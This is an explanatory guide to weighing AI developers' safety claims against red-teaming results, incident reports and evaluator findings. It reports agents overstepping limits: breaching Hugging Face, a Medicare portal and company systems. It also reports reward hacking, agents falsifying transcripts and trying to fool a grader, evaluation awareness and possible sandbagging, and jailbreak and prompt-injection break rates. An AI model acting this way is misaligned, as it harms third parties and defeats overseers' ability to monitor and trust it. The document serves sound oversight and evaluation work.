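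Whether the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 contradict Google's or xAI's documents depends on what those documents claim. The results contradict any claim that the safeguards reliably stop people from getting help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks, because an attack built from publicly known parts got past the safeguards in most of a domain for a few hundred dollars. A claim that Grok 4.5 has better safeguards than Grok 4.3 would be right about biology but wrong in general. According to FAR.AI, developers usually describe their safeguards by comparing them with the previous model's, which doesn't show whether either model is secure.

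Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker, so their results don't refute a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability. But a developer with weak safeguards then depends entirely on that claim, so it becomes the first one to check. Few companies publish tests of how well their safeguards work, so sometimes there is no published figure for red-teaming to contradict.

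FAR.AI recommends its test as a minimum standard, which it says developers can meet with defences that competitors already use. A model that fails is therefore open to attacks its developer could have stopped. A failure is more informative than a pass, because a model that passes may still be open to attacks FAR.AI didn't try.

FAR.AI's public report leaves out details that might help attackers. FAR.AI gave the companies the full version before publication for factual corrections, and governments and established security researchers can ask for it. Other readers have to trust FAR.AI's account of which attacks worked, much as they have to trust a system card, but FAR.AI doesn't sell any of the four models.

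### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, a security company founded by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University, covers far more models. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, one for each release. Its researchers write the benchmarks, run them on new models and publish the results. They keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

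Two of the benchmarks measure safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, each on 54 models. The score is the chance that a single attempt gets through, so lower is better. The newest reports give these figures:

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

None of these models appears in FAR.AI's table. Gray Swan counts any successful attempt, while FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks, which work on most requests in a domain. A model could therefore have a 3% break rate on Gray Swan's benchmark and no universal jailbreaks on FAR.AI's.

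A small success rate per attempt adds up over many attempts. At 1.4%, fifty independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success, and at 6.2% the chance would be 96%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a failed attempt can teach the attacker something or lead the company to close the account. But repeated attempts do raise the risk. According to iAfrica's retelling of a TechCrunch report, the tracker found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

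The number of attempts also varies within the tracker. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, Gray Swan reports the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Gemini's 2.3% over 15 attacks is a much stronger result than GPT-6.2 Sol's 2.3% on a single chemical attempt.

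The tracker also covers behaviour, including reward hacking. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates are relevant to a card's claims about behaviour, not its claims about safeguards.

Gray Swan collects new attacks through public competitions. In the one it held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. About a quarter of the participants broke a model at least once. The break rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Human attackers can adapt, so the competition partly covers what FAR.AI left out. But its overall rate includes attempts by many amateurs, and an expert's success rate could be far higher.

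Gray Swan has more commercial ties to the developers it tests than FAR.AI discloses in its report. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its platform's customers, and announces a $40 million funding round and a $300,000 red-teaming challenge offered with leading AI labs. The company is also releasing 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*, a summary on a news aggregator.

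iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's policy is to fund its public evaluations independently and keep control of the findings. The results are mixed evidence of how well this works. Nvidia is a Gray Swan partner, but its model did worst on prompt injection and in the November competition, which suggests that Gray Swan doesn't shield its partners. OpenAI's models did best on several measures, and readers who want to rely on those results should look for a second source without a link to OpenAI.

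Red-teamers can have the opposite incentive. Gray Swan sells software that protects AI systems against these attacks, and F5 also sells security products, so both benefit when unprotected models look weak. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, has less of that incentive, although it too gets more attention for finding a large gap than a small one.

### Papers that tested an older version

Academic red-teaming papers often describe models that their developers have since replaced. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appeared in January. By July OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6, so a reader can't use the report's GPT-5.2 results to check the numbers in the GPT-5.6 card.

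Newer versions of a model aren't always safer. In 2025, FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade simulated users to accept extreme views, and told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic what it had found. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that the companies' next versions did this far less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. A few months later, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied, but that Gemini had become worse, so Google's fix had not lasted.

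An old paper is most useful as a source of questions about the new card. If the paper found a weakness in one domain, the reader can check whether the card reports testing the new version in that domain with the same kind of request. If it does, and the failure rate has fallen, the developer has probably fixed at least part of the problem. If the card reports no such test, the safeguard claim for that domain is untested, and the old result is a reason to doubt it. That doubt should grow if the same weakness appears in successive versions, as it did outside biology in Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5.

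Repeating the paper's attacks word for word isn't a good check. Timm and colleagues expect published attacks to stop working because companies block the exact wording, though the underlying idea may still work in a new form. A failed repeat may therefore show only that the company blocked that wording, but a successful one is much more informative because it shows that a publicly known attack still works.

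When and how the researchers tested the model matters more than when the paper was published. If they used an API without the product's filters, the developer could have fixed the weakness in the product without changing the model, or changed the model without fixing the weakness in the product.

### Legal barriers to testing and publication

An independent researcher who attacks a commercial model may be breaking its terms of service. Stanford HAI's 2025 policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined the rules of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. The companies' terms did not allow people to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security. Researchers who did so risked a ban or legal action, and the brief reports that companies often suspend people who report flaws.

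In July 2023, many AI companies promised at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. A Stanford HAI brief found that some of them rewarded researchers for finding security flaws, but few strongly encouraged research on safety. People who look for flaws in ordinary software are better protected. Many companies promise not to take legal action against them, established norms cover how to report what they find, and the US Department of Justice offers legal safeguards. The brief proposes the same kind of promise, called a safe harbour, for people who test AI models in good faith. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one.

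Companies have a reason for such rules, since an attacker could claim to be a researcher. But a blanket ban also stops honest testers, who are more likely than attackers to obey it.

Because of the rules, a researcher who depends on an account for other work may decide not to test a model, or may report a weakness privately and never publish it. A lack of published attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model's safeguards work, especially if the model is new or little used and few people have tried to break it. The successful attacks that do get published may also be unrepresentative, because a broken model makes a better headline than one that resisted attack.

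The brief is from February 2025, and companies can change their terms at any time, so anyone planning a test should read the current terms and ask the developer for written permission if the test involves weapons or working cyberattacks. Competitions such as Gray Swan's invite people to attack models, but Gray Swan keeps the models anonymous, so participants can't compare anything with a system card until Gray Swan publishes its break rates.

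## Using reports of misuse and incidents

Reports of misuse and incidents show what has gone wrong outside the tests a developer planned. They also help address evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic suspects models recognise tests more often than its methods can detect, and therefore treats monitoring after release as separate evidence.

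In some incidents a person uses a model to do harm, for example to write scam messages or spy on a company. In others a model does something nobody asked for, such as entering a system it had no permission to use. The two kinds of incident are relevant to different safety claims, though headlines often call both an "AI hack".

Misuse by people is evidence about safeguard claims because it shows whether the safeguards stopped the person. It can also be evidence about capability and threshold claims if the model gave more help than the person could easily have found elsewhere. A model's own unauthorised actions, such as breaking into a company, are evidence about behaviour claims. They are also evidence about capability claims because they show what the model can do. They reveal little about safeguards that the developer had switched off at the time.

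### Who reports incidents, and why

| Source | What it can establish | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' threat reports | What banned users did with the model | The developer picks the cases and can only include misuse it noticed |
| Victims' disclosures | What happened on the victim's systems, and when | The victim may not know which model did it, and wants to look well defended |
| Government statements | Which agencies the incident touched, and when they found out | Officials may want to calm the public or put pressure on a company |
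| Press investigations | Events that a company decided not to announce | Anonymous sources, dramatic headlines, errors copied from other stories |
| Court records and documents released by parliaments | Emails and dates that nobody wrote for the public | They come late, and a lawsuit's allegations are one side's version |
| AI Incident Database, OECD's incident monitor | Whether similar things have happened before | They depend mostly on news coverage |

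Threat reports need particularly careful reading. According to SiliconANGLE's (2025) summary of an OpenAI report, the safeguards had blocked direct malicious requests in every case. The same report described criminal groups in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that used ChatGPT to translate messages and invent investment personas for scams. Both statements can be true, because a request to translate a friendly message isn't directly malicious. The first statement therefore doesn't show that the scammers got no help.

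A developer also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own products. In a threat report from February 2026, OpenAI notes that attackers combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different companies' models at different stages.

The two public databases are best for finding incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and links them to news stories. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, automatically collects news stories for its monitor. An incident that no journalist covered will probably be missing from both, and the number of entries rises when newspapers become more interested in AI.

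### Tracing an incident to its source

1. Follow the links back to the first account by someone with direct knowledge, usually the developer, the victim or a public agency.
2. Identify the model and its version. "Gemini" is a family of models, and "Claude Code" is a product that can run several.
3. Record the conditions. Find out whether it happened in a test or in a customer's hands, and which safeguards were on.
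4. Write down four dates: when it happened, when the developer found out, when the victim found out and when the public did.
5. Find a second account from someone with a different interest, and list the points on which the two disagree.
6. Look up what the card for that model version claimed before the incident.

According to The Decoder, METR says an investigation should establish details including the models, the conditions, the active safeguards, any steps the agent took to deceive people, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

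Relying on a news story alone can lead to mistakes. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) places the testing firm Irregular at the centre of several incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI's technical report describes that breach as the result of an internal evaluation, and OpenAI has said that the incidents in outside evaluators' tests were separate.

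Dates can also be misleading. Some sources date the Medicare breach to 18 June 2026 and others to 19 June. Both are right, because it happened early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it later identified as an espionage campaign. It disclosed the campaign on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers had manipulated Claude Code, the company's coding tool, into doing 80–90% of the intrusion work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

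These figures come from Anthropic, which had the transcripts. An outsider can't check the 80–90% figure, and would need to know whether it refers to a share of the steps, the time or the commands. The 30 organisations were targets, so the number of successful break-ins may be much smaller.

This case is the most relevant of the four to claims about safeguards, because it is the only one in which outsiders misused a product on the market. In the full report, Anthropic calls its safeguards "generally effective" and concedes that attackers keep looking for ways around them. One campaign is consistent with that, but it would contradict a claim that the safeguards prevent Claude's use in real intrusions.

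It is harder to compare the campaign with a particular system card. Claude Code could run more than one model in September 2025, so the product's name doesn't show which card applies. Anthropic's safety policy at the time also had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so the cards of that period made no claim about such a threshold that the campaign could disprove. The campaign is consistent with Anthropic's argument shortly before that models had become useful for cyber operations.

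### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, with its cyber safeguards off. It had meant to isolate its agents, each a separate copy of a model, from the internet and from each other. The agents began getting around the isolation on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories.

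Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it said the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. Anyone who had saved only the first version of the announcement might have expected OpenAI to release that model soon.

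On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI and METR agree on most of the sequence of events but differ about the models' goal. In July OpenAI wrote that the models had gone after the test's solutions in Hugging Face's database. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both are reward hacking, but stealing an answer key would be simpler cheating than researching how to deceive the grader, which is more worrying for a claim that a model behaves honestly under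 supervision.

METR's and OpenAI's accounts of the records may also conflict. METR estimates that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, while OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two may be describing different logs or different attempts. This possible conflict is unresolved, and it matters for any claim that a developer's monitoring would catch a model that misbehaves.

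METR's account is an independent analysis, but OpenAI supplied the transcripts, set the questions and dates, and could redact non-public information. METR also depends on developers for access. It says that it stands by its conclusions, but that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting. Its team spent six days on OpenAI's premises, far less than the weeks or months METR thinks a full investigation could need.

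METR's team couldn't read everything in that time, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. This is a serious weakness, because Sol had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that Sol made errors and tended to describe the agents charitably, and it couldn't rule out that Sol was deliberately deceiving it. METR also did not examine whether safeguards would have prevented the attack, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

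#### What the GPT-5.6 card had claimed

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July, two days before the break-in, and rated Sol below Critical in cybersecurity, partly because it had failed against well-defended software. The break-in appears to refute that rating, since OpenAI's agents found unknown software flaws and compromised a real company.

The research prototype did most of the work, though. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to it and about 5% to Sol. OpenAI writes that a Sol agent reproduced an attack another agent had already carried out, then failed to get much further. The breach is therefore weaker evidence about Sol than the headlines suggested, and it doesn't refute the claim, provided that OpenAI's data are complete. But it shows that AISI's simulated networks weren't misleadingly easy. OpenAI concluded that the capabilities seen there "do apply in real-world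 settings".

The attack provides no evidence about the card's claim that the cyber safeguards block ten times more potentially harmful activity, because those safeguards were off. OpenAI argues that they would have flagged the attack. METR thinks the cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, but it had no mandate to test this. OpenAI also reports that in preliminary experiments its Codex harness and instructions cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to under 1% of the baseline. That figure is relative, so the remaining risk depends on how often the models attacked outside systems at baseline.

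The card's summary of METR's tests fits the incident. METR had found an unusually high rate of cheating, and in July the agents cheated. Readers who took that summary seriously would have been less surprised than those who looked only at the capability ratings.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia couldn't get all the data it was looking for, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament.

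TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach on 11 August while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack. It waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The government announced the breach on 24 September.

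Governments' first statements about an incident need a later check, just as companies' do. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), while his deputy, Richard Marles, said the impact was "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Marles also said that the agent's contact with three other government sites appeared normal. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government sites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

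OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The model was unreleased and no published card covered it, so the breach can't contradict a claim about a model on sale. It can still suggest what to check for related models. The Medicare agent was doing research rather than a hacking test, so if a card claims that a model respects access restrictions, the reader can check whether the developer tested it on ordinary research tasks in which a website refuses a request.

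### Google's three break-ins

In May 2026, Irregular was testing Gemini's hacking skills on fictional companies in an environment that had internet access by mistake. Gemini entered the systems of three real companies. Irregular told Google in late July. Google made sure the three companies knew but did not tell the public until The Wall Street Journal reported the story in September.

According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google argued that the model had done no damage and that its safety checks had worked as intended, because Gemini stopped in each case. The model stopping would be good evidence for a claim about its behaviour if an outsider could check it, but the account comes from Google.

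The Irish Times, ETV Bharat and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* all call the model just "Gemini", so a reader can't match the incident to a model card without knowing the version. It makes sense to ask Google for the version and, until it answers, to look closely at the behaviour section of every Gemini card from that period.

### What a reader can know on release day

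| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Delay from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | About two months or more |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July | 8 to 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 August | 24 September | 98 days |
| Google | May 2026 | Late July | 18 September | 110 to 140 days |

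The Hugging Face delay is short because the victim detected the attack itself. In the table, an incident counts as publicly known once the public can connect it with a developer's model.

These four delays are probably shorter than usual, because the table can't include incidents that haven't been disclosed yet. A recheck five months after release would have caught all four cases, but an outsider can't assume it would catch the next one.

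Someone who checked the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July and searched for incidents at OpenAI would have found nothing, because the incidents that had occurred were not public. Agents in training had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May. The Medicare breach had happened three weeks earlier. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff had found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. These events didn't necessarily involve the version of GPT-5.6 on sale, but they were relevant to how well OpenAI could monitor and contain its models.

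OpenAI had some of the information but didn't recognise its importance. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June staff investigated an alert, linked it to an ExploitGym run and decided not to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

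Other incidents became public because outsiders investigated. In September the Nightingale Collective, a group of researchers, described roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Fortune (2026) adds that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities tied to OpenAI web addresses, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had known. Days later, researchers linked the agents to at least 12 more websites, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026). Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI that the campaign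 was "more sprawling and significant" than it had disclosed. The letter is useful for its references, but it is also an accusation from a politician who wants a response.

Incident disclosure may get faster. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry in October that the company now notifies affected parties before it fully understands an incident. It had reported another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. But OpenAI was still reviewing runs from as far back as November 2025, so older incidents could emerge.

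An empty search result on release day is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe. The reader can search for incidents involving the previous model and the developer's internal models, record the date of the search, and repeat it later.

### What an incident can prove

One verified incident refutes a claim that something cannot happen, but not a claim that it is rare. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of monitored completions, which allows almost 100 attempts per million. A single incident is consistent with that rate, and showing that the rate is wrong would require counts of both attempts and completions.

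Published incident counts rarely come with a second number to compare them with. Malpedia, a library of malware research, lists one attacker group under Anthropic's 2025 espionage report, which covers a single campaign by design, and 37 under its September 2026 threat report. Misuse may have grown, but Anthropic may also have gained users, improved its detection or decided to write about more cases.

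When a denominator is available, the choice of denominator can greatly change the incident rate. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents after a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs, which is roughly one organisation per ten million runs, or fewer. In the ExploitGym test, about 700 of tens of thousands of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, or between 0.7% and 3.5%. Neither figure is the risk that a customer faces.

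The conditions explain much of the difference. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some were impossible. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Customers may see far less of this behaviour when they give agents achievable work, and more when they unknowingly assign an impossible task.

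An absence of reported incidents is even harder to interpret than a count of them, because incidents can go unnoticed. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. The portal's operator had missed the breach, and OpenAI had missed it for almost eight weeks. OpenAI's monitoring also didn't connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until an alert about something else led staff to the evidence.

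A search that finds nothing is better evidence if the searcher discloses how much it covered and how well it detects known cases. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breach of Australian government websites like OpenAI's. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate, but it needs a correction for cases the search would miss. If *n* is the number of transcripts and *d* is the share of real cases that the search detects, the limit is about

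3 / (*n* × *d*)

With 200 million transcripts and perfect detection, the limit is one case in about 67 million. If the search detects only a tenth of real cases, the limit is one in about 7 million. Both limits assume that cases occur independently, but the agents at Hugging Face did not act independently. Readers need *d*, the fraction of real cases the search detects, to use Anthropic's result as more than a general reassurance. The company could estimate *d* by planting known cases among the transcripts and counting how many its search finds.

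## How much confidence the combined evidence gives

Each row of the inventory now lists a claim, the model version it applies to, and any relevant evaluators' reports, leaderboard scores, attacks and incidents. The reader can give the claim one of four ratings.

| Rating | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | An outside source checked the same claim on a comparable version, could have found it false, and didn't | GPT-5.6 Sol scores above OpenAI's 31% threshold in virology (SecureBio's best result was 53.5%) |
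| Partly supported | Outside evidence backs only part of the claim, a narrower version of it, or a close relative of the model | GPT-5.6 Sol is a step up in cybersecurity (it did better in AISI's network attack but found no more severe vulnerabilities for Irregular) |
| Untested | No outside source bears on the claim, or the ones that do would have looked the same either way | Sol's cyber safeguards block ten times more harmful activity (FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Sol or in GPT-5.5) |
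| Contradicted | A comparable test or a verified incident is inconsistent with the claim | The o3 on sale solves about 25% of FrontierMath (Epoch got roughly 10%) |

A rating describes the evidence, not the probability that the claim is true. For example, the claim that a tiny open model can't design a new virus may be rated "untested" even though it is almost certainly true. The "contradicted" rating needs the most care, because many apparent contradictions disappear once the reader compares results for the same model version and settings.

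### Agreement from a source that could have disagreed

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a reader. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true before looking at any outside evidence. That makes the odds 4 to 1. An outside source then tests the claim, imperfectly. If the claim is true, the source agrees with it 90% of the time. If the claim is false, the source still agrees 30% of the time, because its test can miss the problem. The rule is

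odds after = odds before × (chance of this result if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Agreement is three times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false (90% against 30%), so it raises the odds that the claim is true from 4 to 1 (80%) to 12 to 1 (92%). Disagreement is seven times as likely if the claim is false (70% against 10%), so it lowers the odds to 4 to 7 (36%). One disagreement changes the probability much more than one agreement because a source like this rarely disputes a true claim.

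How much the evidence changes the reader's confidence depends on that ratio. If a leaderboard copies its scores from the developer, the scores will match whether or not the claim is true, so the ratio is 1 and the reader's confidence stays at 80%.

Weak tests come close to this. A tester with a small token budget might report "no dangerous capability" 95% of the time for a harmless model and 80% of the time for a dangerous one. That report would raise a reader's confidence that the model is harmless from 80% to about 83%. The increase is small because the test usually misses danger, however honestly and hard the tester worked.

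The result also depends on the starting figure, and readers will differ about it. A developer that has corrected its own errors in public deserves a higher starting figure than one that has quietly dropped thresholds. Someone who started at 50% would reach only 75% after one agreement.

### When four sources share an error

If four sources of this quality all agree with the claim and their errors are independent, the reader multiplies the odds by three for each one. The odds become 324 to 1, a probability of 99.7%.

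Four evaluations that agree could all be wrong for the same reason. If all four used software that kept the model from running its tools, all four would miss the same ability, and the last three results would add nothing to the first.

Statisticians handle this with an effective number of sources. If *n* is the number of sources and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two of them (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), then

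*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With four sources and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent sources is 4 / 2.8, or about 1.43. Three to the power of 1.43 is about 4.8, so the odds rise from 4 to 1 to about 19 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of sources | Confidence after four agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 97.6% |
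| 0.6 | 1.4 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 92% |

The gap between 99.7% and 95% may look small, but the remaining chance that the claim is false is about 16 times as large.

The formula assumes that the sources are equally good and that every pair has the same correlation. It comes from a different problem, where the average of *n* measurements with correlated errors is as precise as the average of *n*_eff independent ones, so using *n*_eff as the exponent of three is an approximation. A cruder model gives a similar answer. If the four sources share a single verdict 60% of the time and judge independently otherwise, four agreements bring the reader's confidence to 94.6%. Nobody has measured the correlation of 0.6, so a reader who uses the formula has to guess it.

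Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of sources can't exceed 1/0.6, or 1.67, so even a thousand agreeing sources would bring the reader's confidence to only 96%. One extra source with unrelated errors would raise it from 95% to 98%.

The same arithmetic applies when three sources agree with a claim and one disagrees. If all four are independent, the reader's confidence ends up at 94%, higher than at the start. If the three agreeing sources share all their errors and only the dissenter worked separately, confidence falls to 63%, even though the count is still three to one.

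### What the sources have in common

Evaluators with early access test the checkpoint that the developer sends them. If that checkpoint differs from the released model in some important way, they will all make the same error. Someone who tests the public product later avoids that error, though the product's filters limit what they can test.

Evaluators may also share software and advice. OpenAI gives them specific guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex. This should improve each test, but it also makes the remaining errors more alike, since a method missing from the guidance is likely to be missing from every test that follows it.

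AISI's experts red-teamed GPT-5.5 with their own method, using Codex to build a custom harness that stored a successful way around the safeguards and reapplied it at every turn. They found a universal jailbreak, one that worked across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided. FAR.AI ran a large search on GPT-5.5 with attacks assembled mostly from public parts and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards between the two tests, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But a reader who had counted several searches like FAR.AI's as separate confirmations that the safeguards held would have been too confident.

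Public benchmarks are another shared source of error, because leaked answers raise the score no matter who runs the test. Private questions can also cause shared errors if two testers use the same set, as OpenAI and SecureBio did for virology. The shared questions make it possible to check the claim that Sol scores about 55%, but the two scores give little more evidence than one would about how much Sol would help someone in a real laboratory.

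Testers can even agree on the wrong thing to measure. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises Anthropic's recommendations on safety tests. Anthropic points out that a model could do well on a refusal test about suicide by refusing every question, and that turning away a user in crisis is itself a failure. Ten testers who all counted refusals would wrongly agree that such a model was safe.

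Some evaluators also draw on the developer's documents. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) lists its public evidence as Anthropic's report and system card, outside research, its own time-horizon measurement, and early results from unreleased tests. Relying on the company's documents is reasonable in a review meant to examine the company's argument, but a reader can't count the system card and the review as independent sources for a number that appears in both.

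Finally, readers may not see every source. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR let participants withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, so readers can't know whether another company took part and withdrew.

It helps to group the sources for each claim by shared checkpoint, harness, question set or documents, and then to count the groups.

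### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

A model that recognises a test can distort every tester's results at once. *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the think tank IAPS, describes the effect on two kinds of test. On a test of dangerous skills, a model may underperform because it recognises that a high score could bring scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal. On a test of behaviour, it may act more honestly or cooperatively than it would with real users. Both errors make the model look safer, so combining the two kinds of test doesn't cancel them out.

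Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5.5 show how hard the results can be to interpret. Apollo put the model in a situation where it understood that a high score might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a test of strategic deception. In the reasoning traces, however, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test. These signs appeared in 52% of the samples with the incentive to underperform and in none of the control samples.

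GPT-5.5 may not sandbag, or it may have guessed that the threat was bait and answered correctly for that reason. Either kind of model would score close to 100%, so the score barely distinguishes between them in the samples where the model was suspicious. The other 48% of samples are better evidence, but a model can be suspicious without writing it down. OpenAI reasonably presents the traces as useful to readers, who can see both the reassuring score and the reason for caution, but this depends on Apollo having access to the traces. A customer who ran the same test would have seen only the correct answers.

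The 52% can't be compared with the later figures of 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the later figures count a different set of samples. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* used a third measure and reported that, in 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how the test would grade it.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can leave the tester with no result to report. Anthropic gave Apollo one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, which quotes the system card, the model recognised tests so readily that Apollo gave this as a reason it couldn't properly evaluate the model's alignment. Claims about the model's alignment should therefore be rated untested on this evidence, though a reader who saw only that Apollo had tested the model might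 count it as support.

According to Kumari, Anthropic admits in its August 2026 risk report that its ways of measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect, and it now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts to make them harder for models to tell from ordinary work.

The structure of the report matters as much as the admission. Anthropic claims that unknown misalignment of a severe and pervasive kind is "very unlikely" in its models, and gives four supporting arguments:

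- Experience with earlier models makes it "unlikely".
- Experience with deliberately adversarial training makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the specific training processes produced it.
- The alignment assessment makes it "unlikely".

Getting from four modest judgements to "very unlikely" requires the same independence as getting from 92% to 99.7%. Evaluation awareness, which Anthropic lists among the limitations, directly weakens the alignment assessment. It also weakens the experience with earlier models, to the extent that that experience came from tests. It affects the argument about training processes less.

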